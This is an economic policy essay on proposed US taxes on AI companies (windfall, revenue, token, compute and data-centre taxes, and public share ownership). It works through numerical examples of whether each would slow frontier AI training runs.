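The tax breaks total $75 billion. If each break is the difference between tax at the 21 per cent rate and the tax the company paid, and the effective rates are for the same year as the breaks, the first four companies together made about $410 billion of US profit and paid about $18 billion of tax on it.

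Some of that $75 billion is delayed rather than lost, because expensing mostly postpones tax. Expensing $1 million of servers saves a company an extra $168,000 of tax in the first year, but at a 7 per cent discount rate the delay is worth about $23,000. Other tax breaks, such as the research credit, reduce tax permanently.

Expensing still matters for investment because it makes the ordinary corporate tax work much like a cash-flow tax for a profitable company that buys equipment with its own money. If the company borrows instead, it can usually deduct the interest as well, so the tax system subsidises the purchase. Suppose it borrows $100 million at 10 per cent to buy servers that bring in $110 million a year later. The project would break even without tax, but expensing and the interest deduction give it a net present value of $1.9 million.

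Developers without taxable profits can share in this benefit by renting chips, as in the equipment leasing that King described. The cloud company that owns the chips claims the deduction, and competition may force it to pass on some of the saving through lower prices.

### Taxes on profit above a threshold

Ramzanali describes 34 possible taxes without recommending any one of them. Ten are on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on automation. The other five are general reforms, such as a higher corporate tax. Ramzanali wants taxes to raise revenue, make data centres pay for the costs they impose on local communities, discourage lay-offs and "speculative investment", and limit the power of large companies. Of these aims, discouraging speculative investment comes closest to slowing AI, although a government could pursue it only to prevent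 a financial crash.

One of the 34 is a windfall profits tax, grouped with those that AI companies and their business customers would pay. Its effect would depend on which companies it covered and how much profit it exempted. If it copied the EU's solidarity contribution, it would take 33 per cent of profit more than 20 per cent above an earlier level. With Nvidia's operating profit a year earlier as the baseline, the first $43.2 billion of its latest quarterly profit would be exempt and Nvidia would owe $11.3 billion on the rest, while OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing.

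A baseline of past profits would become much less favourable to the developers once they made money. Anthropic has made a net loss in every year since its founding, so almost any profit would count as a windfall. Critics of the First World War taxes made the same complaint about the treatment of young companies. If the baseline were instead a 10 per cent return on capital, Anthropic could earn about $14 billion a year before owing anything, based on Mowshowitz's figure of $141 billion for the money it has raised.

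*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University, proposes that AI developers voluntarily sign a binding contract to give away part of any extremely large profits. One suggested threshold is 1 per cent of world economic output, with the share given away rising as profits grow. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would have to earn about $1.2 trillion a year to reach it. Nvidia's latest quarterly net profit was $65.3 billion, which over a full year would come to less than a quarter of that amount.

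The clause is intended to spread the benefits of AI widely, not to slow its development. Its high threshold is meant to keep the expected cost to each company small. The idea relies on companies signing early, while such profits still seem unlikely. No frontier developer is known to have signed. OpenAI once had a related rule, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and gave anything above that to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

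### Taxes on revenue and tokens

Other proposals would reach companies that make no profit. An AI revenue tax would take a percentage of sales. A token tax would charge for each unit of text that a model processes, usually a short word or part of one. The table uses results for the third quarter of 2026 to compare two hypothetical taxes, one of 10 per cent on operating profit and one of 2 per cent on revenue.

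| $ billion | Profit tax of 10% | Revenue tax of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.20 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0.34 |
| Microsoft | 4.59 | 1.85 |
| Nvidia | 7.75 | 2.32 |

The profit tax would raise more money but none of it from the two developers. The revenue tax would add to OpenAI's loss.

Revenue is also hard to compare between companies. Dina notes that Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, a company would record $100 under the first method and $80 under the second. A 5 per cent tax on revenue would then be $5 or $4 on the same sale, unless the law set a common rule.

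A token tax avoids this problem but takes a larger share of the price as prices fall. Suppose a developer sells a million tokens for $10 and the tax is 50 cents, or 5 per cent of the price. If competition cuts the price to $2, the same tax is 25 per cent. Prices are already falling. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. A tax on tokens sold to customers would also miss the computing power used to train models, since developers sell no tokens during training.

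Representatives Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee have proposed a bill with a tax rate that rises with unemployment. The design resembles insurance against job losses, because if AI put many people out of work, the tax would raise more just as revenue from income and payroll taxes was shrinking. Ramzanali notes that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour.

If an AI company's tax rate rose with unemployment, it would also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. In an ordinary recession, the company would face a higher rate while its customers were cutting back. The tax could restrain the use of AI if AI's effects on jobs were severe, but it would do little to restrain a company racing to build a more capable model while unemployment stayed low.

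### Public ownership of shares

On 1 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, that would receive half the shares of large AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) linked the proposal to growing public discontent with AI's consequences. Like a tax on revenue, the share transfer would apply whether or not the companies were making a profit.

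If a company gave the fund as many new shares as already existed, each existing share would represent half as much of the company, and $100 of shares would be worth about $50. For existing investors this would be a capital levy, King's term for a tax on investments already made.

The transfer would affect later investments less. If the company then spent $100 million of its own money on a project that brought in $115 million, the public would bear half the cost and receive half the income, as under a 50 per cent cash-flow tax. The project would still be worth doing, provided investors did not expect a second transfer. Investors in a company that was still below the size limit but likely to outgrow it would fare much worse, because they would pay the whole $100 million and could end up with only $57.5 million of the income.

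Half the shares would not necessarily give the government control. Under Anthropic's prospectus, a single share, held by a company its founders own, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most shareholder matters. A separate trust elects the majority of the board. If the fund received ordinary voting shares, it would have about a quarter of the votes, or somewhat more, because some other shares carry no votes. The fund would share in the profits but could not order the company to stop training a model. Sanders has also called for a moratorium on new data centres, which would directly restrict the supply of computing power.

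### Taxes on data centres and compute

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden have proposed taxes on data centres. Axios describes Warren's as an excise tax and attributes it to the same public discontent as Sanders's plan. Such proposals are more likely to pass since Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, but President Trump could still veto them.

Ramzanali lists several ways to tax a data centre, including charges on its electricity, water, emissions, property or revenue. The operator, owner or cloud provider would pay, though it could pass some of the cost on to the developers that rent from it. A charge on water would encourage an operator to change its cooling system, while a charge on electricity would also encourage it to buy more efficient chips.

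Governments could also withdraw existing tax breaks. Many states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, and Ramzanali's list includes making data centres ineligible for federal tax preferences. Losing the state exemption could matter more than losing federal expensing. If a profitable company had to write off its servers over the normal schedule instead of immediately, it would need about 3 per cent more income from them to break even, based on the user-cost formula and a 21 per cent tax rate. A 6 per cent sales tax on the servers would raise the required income by 6 per cent.

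Ramzanali's list also includes taxes on compute, such as a computer equipment tax, a cloud computing tax, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. A compute tax could fall heavily on a developer with no profits, such as OpenAI. If a 10 per cent tax had applied to the $17.2 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025, and Microsoft had passed on the full cost, OpenAI would have paid $1.7 billion more, equal to 13 per cent of its revenue. Unlike a tax on tokens sold, the tax would have applied to the $10.6 billion of those payments that went on research.

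People who want a compute tax for safety reasons mainly want it to slow frontier AI. A general tax on chips would be an imprecise way to do that, because the same chips are also used to answer customers' questions, forecast the weather and recommend videos. A narrower tax could apply only to very large training runs. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A charge of $1 for every 10¹⁸ calculations would add $100 million to the cost of a training run of that size. The government would then have to measure how much computing each company used and for what, and a developer could try to avoid the charge by splitting its work into smaller runs or moving it abroad.

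## Whether a tax on AI profits would slow frontier development

Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a windfall profit tax would not discourage the use of AI, because taxing a true windfall does not reduce the investment that produced it. This argument applies to frontier developers only if most of the return on a successful model is rent, developers can deduct their costs, failed projects reduce their tax, investors expect the tax rate to stay the same, and developers can still raise the cash they need. All five conditions are closer to being met for Google than for OpenAI.

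### One training run under three taxes

Suppose a developer can spend $10 billion on training a model, including $8 billion on compute. The model will bring in $100 billion in today's money if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a 12 per cent chance of success, the expected income is $12 billion, so the expected profit after training costs is $2 billion.

Suppose a training run costs $10 billion and has a 12 per cent chance of earning $100 billion, but otherwise earns nothing. Its expected value is $2 billion. A 50 per cent profit tax that refunds losses would halve this to $1 billion, because the government would bear half the cost and take half the income. Without refunds, a successful developer would pay $45 billion on its $90 billion profit and keep $55 billion of its income, while a failed one would get nothing back. A 12 per cent chance of $55 billion is worth $6.6 billion, $3.4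 billion less than the run costs. A 30 per cent compute tax would add $2.4 billion to the cost whether or not the run succeeds.

| | Value at a 12% chance of success ($ billion) | Value at a 20% chance ($ billion) | Lowest chance at which the run is worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | +2.0 | +10.0 | 10.0% |
| 50% profit tax, losses refunded | +1.0 | +5.0 | 10.0% |
| 50% profit tax, no refunds | −3.4 | +1.0 | 18.2% |
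| 30% compute tax | −0.4 | +7.6 | 12.4% |

The very promising run would still go ahead under all three taxes. The profit tax with refunds would take more from it than the compute tax would, but it is the only one of the three that never stops a run worth doing. The treatment of losses matters more than the rate. With no tax relief for failed runs, any profit tax above 18.5 per cent would stop the 12 per cent run, including one at the ordinary US rate of 21 per cent.

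Developers also choose how large to make a run, so a tax can shrink even a promising one. Suppose another $1 billion of compute would raise the chance of success from 20 to 21.2 per cent, an improvement worth $1.2 billion. Without tax, the developer would pay for the extra compute. It would also do so under the profit tax with refunds, which halves both the cost and the gain. Under the compute tax, the extra compute would cost $1.3 billion, so the developer would not pay for it. The developer would also decline under the profit tax without refunds, because the larger run would be worth about $0.2 billion less than the smaller one.

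How much either tax would slow frontier development therefore depends on how many training runs, and how much of each run, are only just worth paying for. Nobody outside the companies knows this, and the companies are guessing at the odds that a run will be profitable.

Members of Congress have proposed two taxes on data centres that would be much smaller than the taxes in the table. Senator Wyden has proposed taxing data centres' revenue at a rate in the "low single digits", according to Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*. A 3 per cent tax, passed on in full, would add $240 million to the cost of the invented run, and the developer would drop the run only if its chance of success were below 10.24 per cent. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed charging data centres above one megawatt 1 cent per kilowatt-hour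 of electricity, as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. A data centre drawing a full gigawatt all year would owe $88 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the run.

### How much of the return is rent

A successful run in the example makes a profit of $90 billion on an outlay of $10 billion. If its chance of success was 12 per cent, a government that taxed only successes could take $16.7 billion of that profit before the run stopped being worth doing. If the chance was 20 per cent, it could take $50 billion. The rest of the profit in each case is quasi-rent. A tax authority cannot tell the two cases apart, because the profit is the same and it cannot observe the chance of success.

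In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend taxing rents heavily, and expect that a few dominant AI companies may earn large rents. But they warn that high returns may be a reward for taking risks, and that governments must distinguish expected returns above what investors needed in order to invest from returns that repay earlier investment.

Competition further weakens the premise that returns are mostly rent. If rivals keep adding training runs until the last one only just breaks even, that run earns no rent, however profitable the industry looks. A tax with full deductions and refunds would not deter it, because there would be no rent to tax. The premise is therefore needed only if the tax gives incomplete relief for costs and failures, since the government would then be relying on every run having a comfortable margin.

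The argument is stronger for the companies that supply the chips. In a footnote, Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the producers of compute from its owners, and say that taxing the producers' rents would be efficient. A 50 per cent profit tax gives a chip maker with little competition no reason to charge developers more, because the price that maximises its total profit also maximises the half it keeps. A tax on each chip sold would give it a reason to raise the price. But Nvidia's profit includes a return on past research, and a tax that investors expected to last would weaken the incentive to design later chips.

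### Deductions and failed runs

The premise about costs is nearly true for a profitable American company, which can deduct the cost of domestic research and servers immediately. The research deduction covers engineers' wages, rented computing time and electricity, according to the legal blog post *How AI companies deduct the cost of training compute*. The Tax Foundation defends these rules, arguing that they stop the tax system from discouraging marginal projects.

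A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would end expensing for equipment in data centres where AI makes up at least 20 per cent of use, unless the building meets a high environmental standard. Wyden's plan would end it for new data centres. Lautz and colleagues estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, but that by 2036 it would be reducing revenue by $1.1 billion a year, because companies would claim the same deductions later.

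Ending expensing would raise the income that servers need to break even by only about 3 per cent at today's tax rate, but by about 11 per cent at a 50 per cent rate. Raising the tax on AI profits and ending expensing together would therefore discourage investment by more than the sum of their separate effects.

Losses are a bigger problem. Korinek and Lockwood note that a tax on pure rent must treat gains and losses symmetrically, which is hard to do in practice. American law doesn't refund losses but lets companies deduct them from later profits, so a real developer would be somewhere between the second and third rows of the table. Suppose its run fails and it can use the $10 billion deduction five years later. At a 50 per cent tax rate, the deduction saves $5 billion, which is worth $3.1 billion today at a 10 per cent discount rate. The 12 per cent run is then worth −$0.7 billion. It would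 be worthwhile only if the developer could use the deduction within about 2.7 years.

A company like Google could use it immediately against its advertising profits, provided the new tax counted those profits and losses together. The same tax on the same run would then leave Google with a $1 billion gain and an independent developer with a loss. Some frontier work might move from independent developers to the technology giants. Total spending would then fall by less than the independents cut, and control of the technology would become more concentrated.

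This handicap may be temporary. Anthropic made an operating profit in one quarter of 2026, and a developer with steady taxable profits can use its losses as quickly as Google can. Governments could also pay refunds to companies with losses, which would keep the tax from discouraging investment. Norway did this for oil exploration, and drilling increased greatly. But in the United States, refunds would mean sending billions of dollars to AI companies whose models had failed. Few members of Congress would want to defend that, and a public that wants to tax AI companies is unlikely to support it.

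### What investors expect the rate to be

Suppose a profitable company deducts the run's $10 billion cost when the tax rate is 21 per cent, and the government then raises the rate to 50 per cent before the income arrives. The run costs the company $7.9 billion after the deduction, and the company keeps half of the expected $12 billion in income, for an expected loss of $1.9 billion. If the rate stayed at 21 per cent, the company would have an expected gain of $1.6 billion. It will not start the run if it thinks the chance of the increase is above 45 per cent. The run with a 20 per cent chance of success would still have an expected gain of $2.1 billion even if the increase were certain.

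Few investors can be confident about future taxes on AI. Recent proposals run from ending tax breaks for data centres to Senator Sanders's plan to take half the shares of large AI companies, while congressional Republicans have said little about any new AI tax, according to Leddy's *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*. The government is also most likely to act after one company has made a very large profit, as it was with oil. A developer planning a training run might therefore expect a low tax on a moderate success and a high tax on the very large one that would justify the risk.

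The prospect of a windfall tax may deter AI developers less than drug companies, for two reasons. First, developers usually start selling a model within months of training it, so the government has less time to change the rules between spending and income. Second, a developer with unused losses might gain from a higher rate. Deducting a $10 billion loss carried forward from earlier years would save it $5 billion at a 50 per cent rate, compared with $2.1 billion at 21 per cent. The developer would gain only if the new tax allowed deductions for earlier losses, which Britain's Energy Profits Levy did not.

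### Cash, shares and staff

Even if every training run remains worth doing, companies need money to do it. The hyperscalers fund much of their building from profits, so a tax on those profits could reduce how much they build.

Expensing removes most of this effect. The cloud company in the earlier example has $50 billion of taxable profit left after buying $100 billion of servers. It keeps $39.5 billion of that at a 21 per cent tax rate and $25 billion at 50 per cent. It can afford the same servers at either rate, and the extra tax comes out of money it could have paid to shareholders or spent on things it can't deduct immediately.

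A higher profit tax would encourage the hyperscalers to build for themselves and make them less willing to finance independent AI developers. A company that spends $10 billion on servers needs $10 billion of pre-tax profit to pay for them, because it can deduct the full cost. If it instead buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, it gets no deduction, so it needs $12.7 billion of pre-tax profit at a 21 per cent tax rate and $20 billion at 50 per cent.

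Alphabet already spends more cash than it takes in, so with a higher tax bill it would have to borrow more or build more slowly. American evidence on bonus depreciation suggests that cash shortages are mainly a problem for smaller companies, and Alphabet can borrow on good terms. A young developer would have much more trouble replacing lost cash, but a profit tax would not directly take any from it until it made taxable profits.

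Developers depend on selling shares, and news of a tax can move share prices quickly. On 12 May 2026, Kim Yong-beom, the South Korean president's policy chief, wrote on Facebook that the country should pay its citizens a dividend from taxes on AI profits. Kaohoon International's *South Korean Stocks Drop Sharply* reports that investors at first took the remarks to signal a new tax on company profits. Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating 'Citizen Dividend' From AI* (2026) reports that the main share index fell by as much as 5.1 per cent, then recovered part of the loss after Kim explained that he meant revenue the AI boom was already producing.

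This is good evidence that investors thought a tax would cost shareholders money, but very weak evidence that it would have reduced investment. A share's price includes the rent the company expects to earn, so a tax that took only rent and changed no decisions would still lower the price. South Korea's existing taxes were collecting a great deal from its chip makers. By July the government was planning a fund to spend the windfall partly on AI and advanced manufacturing, according to The Next Web's *South Korea plans a ‘future response fund’* (2026). A tax on AI profits could speed up AI development if a government spends the revenue this way.

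A lower share price makes it more expensive for a developer to raise money. Anthropic's planned sale of 801 million shares would raise about $59 billion at $74 each, the middle of its price range. If an expected tax cut the price by 20 per cent, the sale would raise $12 billion less, which is more than the hypothetical run would cost. The company could make up the difference by selling about 200 million more shares at the lower price. New investors would pay a fair price for their share of the after-tax profits, and the existing owners would bear the cost by holding a smaller part of the company.

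Owners sometimes prefer to raise less money when the share price is low, especially if selling more shares would weaken their control. This motive should be modest at Anthropic, because a special share gives the founders' company a majority on most votes however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells. The effect would be larger for a developer that was still private and dependent on a few backers. It would also be larger if the lower price made investors doubt that the next funding round would succeed, since a half-funded research programme may be worth little.

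Frontier researchers receive much of their pay in shares, and the tax would reduce the value of these too. An award of 10,000 shares at $70 is worth $700,000. If an expected tax lowered the price to $56, the developer would have to offer 12,500 shares to match it. If the tax covered every large AI company, researchers could not escape it by joining another, and most would probably stay. But they would have more reason to leave for a start-up below the tax threshold, a laboratory abroad or an investment firm. Much of the effect of US state taxes on patents came from inventors moving across state borders. Moving to another country is harder, and so is finding a comparable supply of chips there.

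These channels would probably reduce frontier spending a little under a well-designed profit tax, and they would hurt independent developers most. Each would have a much smaller effect than denying relief for losses.

### Buying chips to reduce the tax bill

Expensing can also encourage companies to invest more. At a 50 per cent tax rate, a profitable company that buys $10 billion of servers in December reduces that year's tax by $5 billion. If the rate is permanent, the purchase is only as attractive as it would be without tax, but a manager who cares mostly about this year's tax bill may still buy more.

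A temporary tax can encourage companies to invest more while it lasts if they can deduct the full cost immediately. If the rate is 50 per cent this year and 21 per cent afterwards, a company that deducts $10 billion of servers this year breaks even if they bring in only $6.3 billion in present value. Britain's early levy and Norway's relief of 2020 rewarded investment in oil in much the same way. A one-year windfall tax on technology companies, with expensing, could set off a rush to build data centres.

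The effect would be much smaller if the government taxed the profit in companies' published accounts. If those accounts spread the cost evenly over five years, $10 billion of servers would reduce the first year's profit by $2 billion and the tax by $1 billion. Such a tax would close the loophole but discourage some investment, because companies would have to wait to deduct the rest of the cost.

Extra orders would also do less to speed up AI if chip makers couldn't increase production quickly. The price of chips would rise instead, and some of the tax saving would go to Nvidia. Companies without taxable profits would pay the higher price with no deduction to offset it, unless they rented chips from a cloud company that passed on its own saving.

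### Those who want to spare investment

The Tax Foundation favours taxing AI companies' profits through the ordinary corporate tax because it expects this not to affect investment. In *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu argues that with full deductions for labour and equipment, the tax falls on "supernormal" profits, which economists call rent. He calls it foolish to design taxes to slow the adoption of a technology, and compares this to an imagined nineteenth-century excise meant to hold back the railways. Lautz and colleagues add that existing taxes on companies, capital gains and property are likely to capture any such profits from AI, so there is little need for a special tax.

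Even a small tax on revenue can take a large share of profit. If a company's costs are 90 per cent of its revenue, a 4 per cent revenue tax takes 40 per cent of its profit. If costs are 98 per cent of revenue, the same tax is twice the profit. This is a good argument for taxing profit rather than revenue, but the Tax Foundation's conclusion holds better for Microsoft than for OpenAI, which has no taxable profit from which to deduct its costs.

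Korinek and Lockwood take a similar view of compute taxes. They ask how governments could raise money if AI replaced most human work, which would shrink the revenue from taxing wages. They would tax consumption, including AI services that households buy, while people remain the main consumers. They think a compute tax would discourage investment because it is a tax on productive equipment. In their table of proposals, their advice for such a tax includes "Exempt AI development", which would leave out the computing that people worried about frontier AI most want to tax.

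Korinek and Lockwood give different advice for a later stage, in which AI systems own most of the economy's capital and use much of its output for their own purposes. The government would then tax that capital, including its normal return. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent. If the AI systems' capital would otherwise grow by 20 per cent a year, the tax would reduce its growth to about 15 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood accept this slowdown because the tax lets people consume some of the output now.

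Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, worries less about taxing capital at that stage. He argues that losing some investment matters little if AI has made goods abundant, and that taxing the owners of AI may help people accept the economic system as legitimate. He also doubts that taxation would mean much if people no longer controlled the AI systems they were trying to tax.

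Whether slowing frontier AI would be worthwhile is a separate question. Korinek and Lockwood explicitly exclude taxes meant to steer technology or to make developers pay for risks, including risks to human survival. If training more capable models endangers other people, a tax that doesn't change investment won't reduce that danger. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) include the risks of rapid frontier development among the harms that AI companies impose on others. They distinguish taxes that discourage a harm from taxes that share out gains or pay for regulators. A profit tax could share out gains and pay for regulators well while doing almost nothing to discourage the harm.

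### Those who want a brake

Some writers have hoped that a profit tax would slow AI development. *Capping AGI profits*, a 2023 forum post, proposes a government limit on the extreme profits a company might make from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The cap is meant mainly to share the wealth, but also to discourage companies from pursuing AGI for profit. The sequel, *Reducing profit motivations in AI development*, aims to slow development. It suggests taxing AI profits at rates from 20 per cent to 80 per cent or more, on the theory that the pursuit of profit drives the race between developers, and spending some of the revenue on safety research.

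Whether an 80 per cent tax would slow frontier development depends on whether the government refunds part of developers' losses, which the post doesn't discuss. With refunds, the run with a 12 per cent chance of success would still be worth $0.4 billion, and the government would pay $8 billion towards every failure. Without refunds, a success would leave the developer with $28 billion, so a run would need at least a 36 per cent chance of success to be worth doing. A profit tax meant to slow AI would therefore have to be unfair, in the sense that the government shares gains but not losses. Even then, it would slow Google much less than a new developer, unless the law stopped companies from deducting failed runs from other profits.

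A hard cap on profits has a similar effect, but only on the largest payoffs. If a government let the developer in the example keep no more than $60 billion of the $100 billion, the 12 per cent run would be worth −$2.8 billion, while a safer project that brought in $50 billion would be unaffected. That might suit people who fear the most ambitious projects. The effect would also depend on investors believing, years in advance, that the cap would apply.

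A tax on inputs would slow development more directly than a tax on profits. The economist Simon Johnson has called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Albrecht (2026), who quotes Johnson in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, accepts that the tax would slow automation but objects that it would also raise costs in fields such as drug discovery and weather forecasting, because compute is used to make almost everything else. He thinks there may even be a case for a subsidy, because others learn from each company's work. *Data Taxation* proposes taxing training data instead, in a way meant to spare models that pose no risk of becoming AGI.

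The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes a narrower tax on the compute that AI companies use for research and development. The rate would rise with the amount of compute used, up to a hard limit. On this view, taxes suit harms that grow gradually, while limits suit harms that could arrive suddenly, such as losing control of a model. A tax lets the most valuable work continue, but the government has to guess what rate will have the effect it wants.

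One blogger estimates that final training runs use only about 10 per cent of the compute that goes into AI research and development, so a tax that covered only those runs would miss most of the work that makes models better. On that estimate, a developer that used $8 billion of compute on its final run would use about $80 billion on research and development as a whole. A 30 per cent tax would cost it $2.4 billion if the tax covered only the final run, and $24 billion if it covered all research compute. The broader tax would slow development much more, but it would be harder to check, because the same chips can serve customers and run experiments at different times of day.

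A compute tax also becomes less effective as AI becomes more valuable. If success pays $100 billion, a rate of just over 25 per cent is enough to stop the run with a 12 per cent chance of success. If success pays $150 billion, the rate has to be more than 100 per cent. Better methods also weaken the tax. If the developer can do the original run with $4 billion of compute instead of $8 billion, the run has an expected value of $4.8 billion even after the 30 per cent tax. The blogger sees some advantage in this, because a fixed limit allows unused chips and ideas to build up, and progress could then jump when the limit ends. But a government that wanted to slow development steadily would have to keep raising the rate, while developers lobbied against each increase.

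Gordon and Patel point out that slowing AI and raising money are conflicting goals, as the invented run shows. If the run has a 12 per cent chance of success, the 30 per cent compute tax stops it and so collects nothing. If the chance is 20 per cent, the run goes ahead and the tax collects $2.4 billion. The 50 per cent profit tax with refunds doesn't stop the run in either case, and collects an average of $1 billion at 12 per cent and $5 billion at 20 per cent. A government that wanted both results could use a profit tax for revenue and a compute tax for delay, but a successful compute tax would reduce the profits available to tax.

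### Rivals and other countries

Competition weakens the effect of both kinds of tax on development. Suppose a developer that skips the 12 per cent run expects to lose $5 billion of existing business to a competitor with a better model. Under the 30 per cent compute tax, going ahead is then $4.6 billion better than skipping it. The risk of losing business would also weaken the effect of a profit tax without refunds. But if the tax slows every competitor, each risks losing less by waiting, so a tax on the whole industry could have more effect than one company's response would suggest.

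Neither tax would slow developers in countries that didn't adopt it. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from a think tank that generally opposes such taxes, warns that an American compute tax would push investment and innovation abroad. Albrecht suggests Canada and the Gulf states as likely destinations for training runs. Lautz and colleagues make the same point about the data-centre proposals, which would not apply to investment outside the United States.

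A compute tax encourages a company to move its training abroad, while a profit tax encourages it to move its patents and reported profits, which it can do mostly on paper without necessarily slowing or relocating any research. Moving a training run requires finding enough chips and electricity elsewhere, and American tax law adds a further cost because companies must spread deductions for foreign research over 15 years. For a profitable company paying 21 per cent, that delay would reduce the value of the tax relief on $10 billion of research by about $1 billion. The 30 per cent compute tax would cost $2.4 billion, so the company might still gain by moving the run. A 10 per cent compute tax would cost $0.8 billion, less than the company would lose by moving. A developer with no taxable profits would lose less from the delay, so a lower compute tax could be enough to make it move.
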